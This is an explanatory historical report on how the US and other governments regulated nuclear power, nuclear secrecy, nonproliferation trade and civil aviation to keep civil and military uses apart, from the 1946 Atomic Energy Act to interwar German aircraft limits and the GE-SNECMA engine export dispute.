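The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors if they had a licence. The AEC issued licences in two steps. A company first submitted a safety analysis and received a construction permit if the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose undue risk. After building the plant, the company had to satisfy the AEC that it was safe before loading fuel and starting the reactor. The AEC had too little experience to write standards for every design, so it judged reactors case by case. The Act provided for hearings and judicial review, but it also barred the AEC from licensing foreign-controlled companies, or anyone whose licence the AEC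 thought would harm the common defence (U.S. Congress, 1954). The AEC therefore regulated reactor owners for both safety and security.

Companies did not rush to invest once they were permitted to, because nuclear electricity would cost much more than electricity from coal for years and nobody knew which reactor design was best. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of the companies' own research and waive fuel charges for seven years. By August, five companies or groups had announced plans, more than the AEC expected. The Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted to go faster, and in 1956 two of them proposed a bill for the government itself to build six pilot plants. Congress narrowly rejected it.

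Companies also worried about a catastrophic accident. In 1957 a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the AEC estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk bankruptcy for the rest. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, about 8 per cent of the property damage in the Brookhaven estimate. This solved the companies' problem, but taxpayers took on much of the risk, and people living near reactors would bear any losses above the cap.

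By this time the AEC was making bombs, promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, on the Michigan shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's committee of outside safety experts had reservations, but the AEC granted the construction permit. Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.

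Companies that owned reactors still had to lease their enriched fuel from the AEC. Congress ended this rule in 1964, first allowing private ownership and later requiring it. By then utilities had begun to order reactors on commercial terms, so the government had less reason to finance their fuel. It kept the enrichment plants and charged companies for enrichment. The government lost little control by giving up ownership of the fuel, because the new owners still needed licences and had to account for the material.

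Congress broke up the AEC in the 1970s, partly because the agency's duties conflicted. Walker and Wellock think that by putting military and promotional work first, the AEC gradually damaged its credibility as a regulator and weakened public confidence in its safety programmes. Critics drew a great deal of material from public hearings, held from January 1972 to July 1973, on whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The oil embargo of late 1973 added another motive, since the government now wanted one agency to develop all kinds of energy. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing and safety on 19 January 1975. The rest of the AEC, including both its promotional and its weapons work, went to an energy research agency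 that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

The main changes for a company were these:

| | After the 1946 Act | After the 1954 Act | After the 1964 Act | From 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it own a power reactor? | No | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence |
| Could it own enriched fuel? | No | No, it leased the fuel | Yes, with a licence | Yes, with a licence |
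| Who judged reactor safety? | AEC | AEC | AEC | NRC |
| Who controlled Restricted Data? | AEC | AEC | AEC | The energy research agency, then DOE |

### Secrets that begin in private hands

Congress kept the Restricted Data category in 1954, and its definition still covered the use of nuclear material to produce energy. Companies could build reactors because the AEC released the information they needed. Anything it had not released remained secret, no matter who had thought of it, so officials could in theory claim a private citizen's sketch of a new bomb design. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that ordinary classification is narrower, covering only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

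The government tested this power against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block its publication. The magazine's lawyers argued that Morland had used material any diligent person could find. The government answered that the core of the article had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined.

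In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. Warren did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that took a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends in developing the weapon, which only five countries had. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers print in 1971. Those papers dealt with past events, the government had not convincingly explained how publishing them would do harm, and no specific statute prohibited their publication.

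Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but nobody could undo a thermonuclear war. This reasoning is hard to dismiss, but Warren compared the worst outcomes on each side without estimating how much the article would change the chance of war. On that basis, a judge could suppress almost anything useful to a bomb designer. Warren was also deciding a technical question from written statements by experts who disagreed. He considered appointing his own panel but concluded that it would only add more opinions.

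The order made it difficult to argue about the case in public. In a June 1979 recording (Minnesota Public Radio, 1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could not discuss the article's contents or even confirm or deny what others had published. That September, newspapers printed the main ideas, and the government dropped the case. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and The Progressive published the article in November. Because the case ended this way, no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows such an order. Warren's opinion is an example of a judge enforcing the law against a publisher, but it does not bind other courts.

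The Progressive case was also a weak test of private invention, because, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out, Morland had pieced together things the government already knew and had classified. SILEX, by contrast, was a new process for enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and USEC, an American enrichment company, bought rights to it in 1996. The process could make reactor fuel cheaper, but it could also help someone make bomb material.

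In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that parts of the process were Restricted Data. The department had to announce this under a rule it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private discoveries at all. The rule allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify such discoveries, in writing and with public notice. The SILEX notice was a few paragraphs long and named the process and the companies, but it did not describe the secret elements or give reasons for classifying them.

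SILEX was unusual but not unique. DOE's director of classification told FAS of at least one other case, which involved a different laser enrichment method. A former director recalled that the government had also classified some laser fusion work by a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. In 1972 the AEC had instructed anyone working on isotope separation to come forward as soon as they had shown that a process worked, so that it could advise them on secrecy.

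The owners of SILEX did not object to the decision and had little reason to, since they needed American approval to build a plant and secrecy would keep the details from competitors. The American and Australian governments had signed a cooperation agreement in 2000, and both classified the technology in 2001, as the company's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* recounts. A company could still develop the technology and seek to profit from it, and the NRC later licensed a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, over objections from FAS and others that the process would make the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

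An inventor who wanted to publish, or whose business depended on open collaboration, might instead ask a court to decide whether the government may make a private discovery secret when it neither paid for the work nor supplied any of the information. Secrecy News noted in 2001 that no court had decided whether laws of this kind are constitutional, and the quiet agreement over SILEX did not bring the question before one.

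## How was peaceful nuclear trade separated from weapons?

By the mid-1950s American companies could own reactors, and several governments wanted to sell reactors abroad. They needed a way to help other countries generate electricity without also giving them the means to make a bomb. Secrecy was little help, because a customer has to know how its own reactor works.

### One plant, two products

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with up to about 5 per cent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer 93 per cent. A modern enrichment plant spins uranium gas through chains of centrifuges, each of which removes a little more of the uranium-238. Operators can make bomb material with the same machines by connecting them differently or by passing the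 uranium through again.

Most of the work of enriching natural uranium for a bomb is done by the time it is reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If the plant loses none of those 7, removing 860 of the others leaves 140 atoms, 5 per cent of them uranium-235, which is reactor fuel. Removing about 132 more leaves about 8 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, which is bomb material.

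Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and atoms are harder to sort at some concentrations than at others. Engineers therefore measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, gives an example in which the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Each kilogram of 5 per cent fuel takes 7.29 SWU to produce. Making one kilogram of 93 per cent uranium takes 19.7 kg of that fuel and another 58 SWU.

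work already done = 19.7 × 7.29 ≈ 143.6 SWU

share of the total = 143.6 ÷ (143.6 + 58.0) ≈ 71 per cent

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, puts the share at about 90 per cent for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which some research reactors use.

A large reactor needs about 20,000 kg of fuel a year. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can enrich that much, and Holdren's figures imply that the same machines could make enough uranium enriched to 93 per cent each year for about 15 simple bombs or nearly 30 efficient ones. Before June 2025 Iran had too little enrichment capacity to fuel its single power reactor, but in theory enough for at least six simple bombs a year.

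Plutonium raises the same problem, because a reprocessing plant can separate it from a reactor's spent fuel for use in new fuel or in weapons. A power reactor's spent fuel is only about 1 per cent fissile plutonium, but 20,000 kg of it contains about 200 kg, and 8 kg is usually assumed to be enough for a first bomb. The Center thinks the low percentage means power reactors are not a major threat, but it is more reassuring that reprocessing plants are harder to build and hide than enrichment plants, as Holdren points out.

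### International ownership, 1946

The first American answer was that no country should own such plants. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, whose five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority to run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries would keep the safer work, such as research. (Some people had proposed international control of aviation between the wars.)

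Acheson's committee, which included General Groves, wrote that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope. If countries owned enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the enriched uranium. If only the Authority could own them, any other plant would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would only have to find it.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. It could keep making bombs until a later stage, which the report did not specify. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable industrial country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The consultants also admitted that the finished scheme would remove nearly every American advantage (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

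Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and said that no country should be able to veto them. Delegates applauded, then complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union responded within days by proposing to ban the bomb first and settle the controls afterwards. When Baruch's proposal came to a vote on 31 December, the Soviet Union abstained. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

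Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved it. Hatz, citing Boudreaux and colleagues, reports one view that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They add that by mid-1946 the American administration, too, had lost whatever hope it once had.

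Papers from Stalin's files lend some support to the second view. According to the summary of the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. But most of the papers date from the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Baruch had long since announced his terms by then, so the papers are poor evidence of how Stalin would have answered a gentler offer in the spring. His crash programme to build a bomb was already under way, which is probably better evidence that he would have refused such an offer too.

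### Access in return for inspection

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious bargain to the United Nations, later known as Atoms for Peace. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that used it only for peaceful purposes. He also wanted governments to deposit nuclear material with a new international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, but it mainly carried out inspections and provided technical help instead of storing nuclear material as he had proposed. Countries would own their plants, subject to outside inspection, which was close to the arrangement that Acheson's committee had dismissed.

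Critics say that Atoms for Peace taught countries how to make bombs. Their best example is India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Defenders usually reply that other sellers would have supplied the technology, or that countries would have built reactors themselves without inspection. This argument works better for later sales than for the Indian reactor, because India had promised to use the reactor peacefully but had not accepted IAEA inspection of it.

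The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned the bargain into a general rule. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. In return they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Boudreaux, again in Hatz's account, argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

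The treaty also requires members to put safeguards on certain exports. Steel and screws go into bombs too, so it covers only nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds that can fuel a bomb. As Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, explain, a committee of exporting countries turned that phrase into a "trigger list" of items such as reactors and enrichment plants. (Hua and Desai work for a fusion company, which gains from a narrow reading of the treaty, but the paper's account of the lists is standard.)

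After India's test, the main suppliers began meeting in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included France, which had not yet joined the treaty, and published common export guidelines in 1978. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had built much of a secret bomb programme with ordinary industrial equipment. The group responded in 1992 with a second list, for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Its members also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material.

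### One shipment of fuel

Suppose an American company wants to sell a year's fuel to a power company in a country without nuclear weapons.

1. The two governments first conclude a cooperation agreement. The buyer's government promises not to use the fuel for explosives, accepts IAEA safeguards, and agrees not to reprocess the fuel or pass it on without American consent. Congress can block the agreement.
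2. The seller applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for an export licence. The commission asks the executive branch whether the sale would harm the common defence, and the buyer's government confirms that the agreement covers the shipment.
3. When the fuel arrives, the buyer's government adds it to the inventory that it reports to the IAEA. A year's supply is some 40 large fuel assemblies, each with its own number.
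4. Inspectors count the assemblies, take measurements, and check the seals and cameras they have left at the plant. They go on tracking the fuel after it leaves the reactor, because it now contains plutonium.
5. If material is missing and the government cannot explain why, the IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. There the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

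Exporting know-how requires separate approval from the US Energy Department, and exporting dual-use parts requires separate approval from the Commerce Department. Some sellers go further than the rules require. Russia, for example, supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes it back after use, so the plutonium in the spent fuel leaves Iran.

### How many countries got the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Ten countries had built them by 2026, and nine still had them, because South Africa had dismantled its own.

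The treaty is only partly responsible. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger. The United States had also promised to protect many of the countries that could have built a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes in the 1970s. The treaty's defenders answer that restraint is easier when inspectors can show each country that its neighbours are keeping their promises too. Both explanations are plausible, and ten cases are too few to separate their effects.

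India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without joining the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only specific facilities in those countries. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all treaty members at the time.

Iraq's programme exposed the main weakness of the original safeguards. Inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq did its most important work elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol. In countries that agree to it, inspectors get more information and wider access, including the right to collect environmental samples outside declared nuclear sites.

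Better detection would not have been enough to stop North Korea from building a bomb. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused the access they asked for, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iran is the hardest current case. It had 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Holdren estimates that this uranium was 97 per cent of the way to weapons grade. Enriching it the rest of the way would take roughly 2 per cent of the work Iran's plants could once do in a year, and would yield enough for 11 to 14 bombs. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites and had not said what became of the uranium (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections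 resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Inspectors also had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

Iran objects that two nuclear-armed countries attacked sites under safeguards. The United States answers that Iran enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose and refuses to give the IAEA access. Even governments that accept the American answer may notice that allowing inspections did not protect Iran's plants from attack.

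### An unequal bargain

Many countries complain that the treaty limits legal nuclear status to the five powers that had the weapons by 1967 and sets no deadline for them to disarm. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that successive drafts at the 2026 review conference dropped references to the urgency of disarmament and to the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping weapons indefinitely. The conference then failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

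The deleted passages are better evidence for the complaint than the failed conferences are. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the immediate disputes at those conferences were over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026.

The treaty's defenders reply that a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, which may be why the treaty still has 191 members. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although agreements between Washington and Moscow did more to reduce it than the NPT did.

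The same complaint extends to trade. The treaty promises members peaceful technology, yet the suppliers, meeting among themselves, have made enrichment and reprocessing plants very hard to buy. They argue that a country with a fuel plant and a stock of fuel has already done most of the enrichment for a bomb (71 per cent in Holdren's example). They can offer finished fuel instead, but the buyer then depends on foreigners who could cut it off.

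The suppliers weakened their own case in 2008, when they exempted India from the rule they had adopted in 1992. India got access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Supporters of the exemption pointed out that India would put more of its civilian reactors under inspection. India did so, but kept its military plants closed to inspectors.

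## Why did civil aviation stay mainly under commercial and safety rules?

Nuclear exporters could list the equipment that makes bomb material and leave most other trade alone. Nobody could have written such a list for aircraft just after the First World War, because the first airlines mostly flew military aircraft left over from the war. Vocke's (1981) history of German aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934*, records that Allied inspectors had approved 135 civil aircraft in Germany by March 1921, and that 122 of them were former military machines. Airliners could presumably be turned into bombers too. Governments spent much of the next 15 years looking for a way to prevent that, mostly without success, and ended up regulating civil flying for safety and commerce anyway.

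### Patents and airspace

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the most important aircraft patents, and any other firm that built an aeroplane risked a lawsuit or a high royalty. Congress voted money to buy the patents, by compulsion if necessary. Under that pressure, the manufacturers formed a pool in July that let each member use the others' patents for a flat fee per aircraft. The patents stayed with their owners, whereas Congress abolished private patents on atomic weapons in 1946. The pool was still operating in 1972, when the Justice Department sued to break it up on the grounds that it reduced competition.

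Before the First World War, lawyers debated whether the air above a country was free to all, like the high seas. After four years of air raids, few governments still thought it was. The *Paris Convention* (1919) gave each state complete sovereignty over its own airspace and let it close areas for military reasons if it treated other members' aircraft alike. Article 5 barred aircraft from non-member countries, including Germany, unless they had special permission.

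### Germany's nine rules

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force but allowed it civil aviation, without explaining how to tell the two apart. In May 1921, under threat of an occupation of the Ruhr, Germany agreed to accept whatever definition the Allies chose. The Allies announced one almost a year later.

Meanwhile no German factory could legally build aircraft. Junkers turned its light alloy into suitcases and cutlery, and Albatros made furniture. Some firms kept building aircraft anyway, and in February 1922 the Allied control commission counted 190 that Germans had built, or were still building, in breach of the ban. The Allies eventually settled for a quarter of them.

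The ban ended on 5 May 1922, and nine rules took its place. The limits for civil aircraft, which a French minister described in Papers Past's *German Air Traffic* that summer, were:

- **Speed:** 170 km/h, measured at a height of 2,000 metres.
- **Ceiling:** 4,000 metres.
- **Load:** 600 kg, including the crew and instruments.
- **Range:** no fixed distance, but a maximum quantity of fuel.
- **Airships:** 30,000 cubic metres of gas for rigid types, 25,000 for semi-rigid and 20,000 for non-rigid.

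With a crew of two aboard, the 600 kg limit left room for perhaps four or five passengers. Anything above these limits counted as military, as did any aircraft that could fly without a pilot or take military fittings. Germany also had to declare its aircraft factories, register every pilot and student pilot, and keep no more spare engines than its civil fleet needed.

The Allies let the Zeppelin works at Friedrichshafen build an airship of about 70,000 cubic metres, more than twice the limit, because the United States had ordered it. The State Department's notes on the treaty, *Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, record the decision.

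A committee of guarantee under a British air force officer enforced the rules. Before building a new type of aircraft, a company had to send the committee a description, which it checked against the limits. Committee members also inspected the factories. Companies learned to submit several versions of a design so they could choose between them later, and they left many of the approved types unbuilt.

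The committee applied the rules to existing aircraft as well. In November 1922 Germany had to scrap the Staaken E 4/20, a four-engined, all-metal airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. The Allies objected mainly to its top speed of over 200 km/h, which made it nearly as fast as the best fighters of 1920, the year it was completed. The Allies also condemned six survey aeroplanes belonging to the national mapping office, although these were by then too old for any air force to want.

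The Allies judged German civil aircraft by their performance but British ones by their purpose. The air minister told Parliament that a British aircraft flying to Germany was civil if it had been designed only for commercial use and was not of a military type (Hansard, 1923). The Allies didn't rely on stated purpose for German aircraft because a country rearming in secret would describe its bombers as commercial. But German manufacturers suspected that the real aim was to cripple a competitor.

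Their spokesman, quoted in Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, said that there was not yet a sharp line between military and civil aircraft. He also argued that the rules made flying more dangerous, because an airliner should cruise on about two-thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather, and a limit on performance encouraged designers to leave out that reserve. His engineering point was sound, though he was an interested party.

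Germany could retaliate because it lay across the air routes of central Europe. In July 1924 it applied the Allied limits to foreign aircraft, which shut out the large new airliners of Britain's Imperial Airways. The airline had to substitute a single four-passenger aeroplane, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Size of Aeroplanes* (1924). France feared that Britain would want to relax the rules to protect Imperial Airways.

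The Allies did relax them in June 1925, but only a little. The speed limit rose to 180 km/h and the load to 900 kg, as the foreign secretary explained in Hansard's *German aviation restrictions* (1925). Aircraft had improved much faster than that in three years. (Later governments met the same difficulty when they controlled computers and chips by a performance number.)

### Building abroad

The German government had meanwhile offered aircraft makers money to set up branches abroad. Junkers went to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach to Denmark and Heinkel to Sweden. Engineers there could keep designing aircraft that they could not legally build at home.

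In 1924 Junkers developed the G 24, a three-engined airliner that exceeded the limits. So that it could at least begin construction, Junkers applied for approval of a weaker "G 23" with various smaller engines. Trials showed that only the version with three powerful engines could make money, and the committee had not approved that one. Junkers flew it on German routes in 1925 anyway, under the name G 23. The aircraft had Swedish and Swiss registrations, and affiliated companies in those countries were the official owners.

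The arrangement nearly collapsed when regional airlines held public ceremonies to name three of the "Swedish" aircraft after German places. The transport ministry, fearing trouble with the Allies, reprimanded Junkers, and the *Dresden* was quietly renamed the *Diana*. Vocke also describes how Dornier's large flying boats, built near Pisa, carried Italian registrations on the route from Danzig to Stockholm.

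The Allies gave up the performance limits in May 1926, as relations improved, and dissolved the committee that September. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force. It agreed to let no more than 36 members of its army and navy hold pilot's licences over six years, and to keep lists of its factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations.

It is hard to say how much the limits improved security. They held back German design at home for four years, and perhaps delayed the training and production on which an air force depends. But new German aircraft registrations rose from 52 in 1922 to 310 in 1925, while the rules were still in force. In Sweden, beyond the inspectors' reach, the Junkers works built both the G 24 airliner and a military version of it. Germany announced its new air force in March 1935, almost nine years after the limits ended, so they explain little of the delay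 and only part of the failure to prevent it.

### Internationalising the airlines

At the League of Nations in Geneva, diplomats preparing for a disarmament conference spent several years trying to define civil and military aviation for every country. They started from the rules for Germany, according to the State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. The conference opened in February 1932, and France proposed the more drastic solution of putting civil air transport under international management.

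The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) argued that putting weapons on a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one, so any agreement to cut air forces depended on preventing countries from using their airlines in war. Disarmament would make the problem worse, because if every government scrapped its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bomber force. A later League of Nations paper for the conference (1932) suggested placing only the civil aircraft that exceeded set limits under an international regime.

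Stanley Baldwin, then the dominant figure in Britain's coalition government, gave the fear its best-known expression in November 1932, when he told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* (2009) notes that in the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

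British manufacturers objected that an international authority would share out aircraft orders according to politics instead of competition, and the Air Ministry's advisers reportedly disliked the government's plan too (Evening Post, *Aircraft Quota*, 1932). In February 1933 the British minister Anthony Eden told the conference that unregulated air development would "bring stark tragedy in its train" (Papers Past, *Control of Aviation*). The American delegate answered that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. His argument had some merit, since most American airliners flew far from any foreign capital.

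A committee of 18 powers then tried to determine whether effective control was possible in practice. It had reached no agreement when Germany walked out of the conference that October. In June 1935 a member of Parliament asked Eden to have the conference recalled to discuss the plan, which by then included an international air police. Eden saw no useful purpose in recalling it, according to Hansard (1935).

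Zaidi (2011), in *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'*, traces such schemes from 1920 to 1945. In its later plan for atomic energy, the Acheson committee also preferred international ownership to inspecting what each country owned. The airline schemes had an additional weakness, because an international company would still have kept its aircraft at national airports, where a government planning a war could seize them overnight.

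### Rules for ordinary flying

By the time the Geneva talks failed, governments had already written many ordinary laws about flying. Aircraft makers and airlines in the United States had asked for federal regulation because crashes frightened off passengers and investors, and Congress gave the job to the US Department of Commerce in 1926. Under the department's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1926), officials judged an aircraft by features such as the strength of its wings and landing gear, its cockpit arrangement and its engine installation. They did not object to a faster aircraft as long as it was structurally sound. Flying without a certificate could bring a $500 penalty.

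Governments could choose whether to put civil aviation under civilian control. When the Geneva conference asked them how they organised it, South Africa replied that its Department of Defence was in charge (League of Nations, 1932).

In 1938 Congress added economic regulation. A new agency decided which airlines could fly each route and approved their fares, much as other agencies did for railways. Foreign policy and defence did affect decisions about international routes, which needed the president's approval, and in the Waterman case of 1948 the Supreme Court declined to review his decisions. Congress began to remove the controls on domestic routes and fares in 1978 but kept the safety rules.

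In late 1944, near the end of the Second World War, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to negotiate rules for international civil aviation. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main long-distance routes but got little support. The United States, which had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft and expected to dominate the market, wanted its airlines to compete freely. Britain, which had few modern airliners, preferred an international body that would share out the traffic. The delegates could not agree on who could fly where, and left most of that to deals between pairs of governments.

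States did agree on safety. The Chicago Convention set up what became the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes common technical standards, and members normally recognise each other's certificates if these meet the standards. The convention covers only civil aircraft. Aircraft used in military, customs and police services are state aircraft, which may not enter another country's airspace without permission.

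The convention therefore classifies an aircraft by its use. A Douglas DC-3 is civil when it carries paying passengers but not when it carries soldiers for an air force. Britain and Germany had adopted a similar test in their air agreement of 1927, which treated even state-owned aircraft as civil if they did only commercial work (FCDO, 1928). Because the test does not depend on speed or ceiling, designers can improve an airliner's performance without changing its civil status.

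The obvious objection, which the French raised in 1932, is that how a government uses an aircraft today does not reveal how it will use it in a war. The convention does not resolve this, but it lets each state close its airspace in an emergency and restrict flights over sensitive areas, and it does not stop governments from controlling exports.

### Security inside the civil system

A government could deny a rival a civil technology without controlling the aircraft itself, by restricting a material such as helium. Helium lifts an airship almost as well as hydrogen but does not burn, and the United States had nearly all the usable supply before the Second World War. Congress restricted its export in the 1920s because the navy wanted it for airships. After the German airship *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in May 1937, Congress allowed foreign sales for non-military purposes if several cabinet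 members all consented.

The Zeppelin company asked for enough helium to fill its next passenger airship. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, before the gas had left, and the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to approve the sale. Most of his colleagues thought an airship had little military value, but the law gave each of them a veto, and President Roosevelt could not change Ickes's mind. The new airship flew on hydrogen instead. In 1939 it cruised off the British coast, listening for radar signals. This lends some support to Ickes's distrust of German intentions, although his refusal did not prevent the flights.

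### Airlines as a military reserve

American law requires US citizens to hold at least 75 per cent of the voting shares in a US airline and to have actual control of it. The minimum was set at 51 per cent in 1926 and rose to 75 in 1938. The European Union requires majority ownership by its member states or their nationals. Defenders of the American rule say that the country must be able to count on its airlines in wartime. The rule also protects existing airlines from foreign rivals and gives negotiators something to trade for routes, so both groups have reasons besides security to support it.

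The military does need civil aircraft in wartime. Since the early 1950s, American airlines have promised aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in return for a share of the government's peacetime business. The government called on them for the Gulf War in 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The diplomats at Geneva had wanted to prevent governments from taking over airliners for military use, but the United States now arranges this by contract, for transport instead of bombing, and few people object.

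### The French engine and the B-1 bomber

In 1971 General Electric (GE) and the French state engine maker SNECMA agreed to develop an engine for medium-sized airliners. GE would supply the core (the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine) from an engine it was developing for the American B-1 bomber. It planned to ship cores to France in 1973, where SNECMA would combine them with its own parts. In 1972 the Nixon administration refused the export licence on national security grounds.

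GE offered a compromise in early 1973. It would delay the first shipment until late 1974, take responsibility for assembling the engine, and do the most sensitive tests in the United States. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)* set out the choice for Nixon. The State Department wanted to approve the licence. The Defense Department thought the physical safeguards were still too weak and preferred an engine made entirely in the United States.

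Much of the argument was about money. The engine would cost about $350 million to develop, which neither GE nor its American competitor Pratt & Whitney wanted to pay alone. If American firms stayed out, Europeans might form a consortium of their own. On the other side, a joint venture would strengthen SNECMA as a future competitor. The government had also spent about $100 million on the relevant part of the bomber engine and wanted some of it back. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which it expected to raise about $80 million:

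$80 million ÷ $20,000 = 4,000 engines

The security decision about the export licence had become mixed with a negotiation over payment. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it before any sales. But as Flanigan pointed out, a low royalty was not a lawful ground for refusing a licence. GE's existing contract also did not oblige it to pay more.

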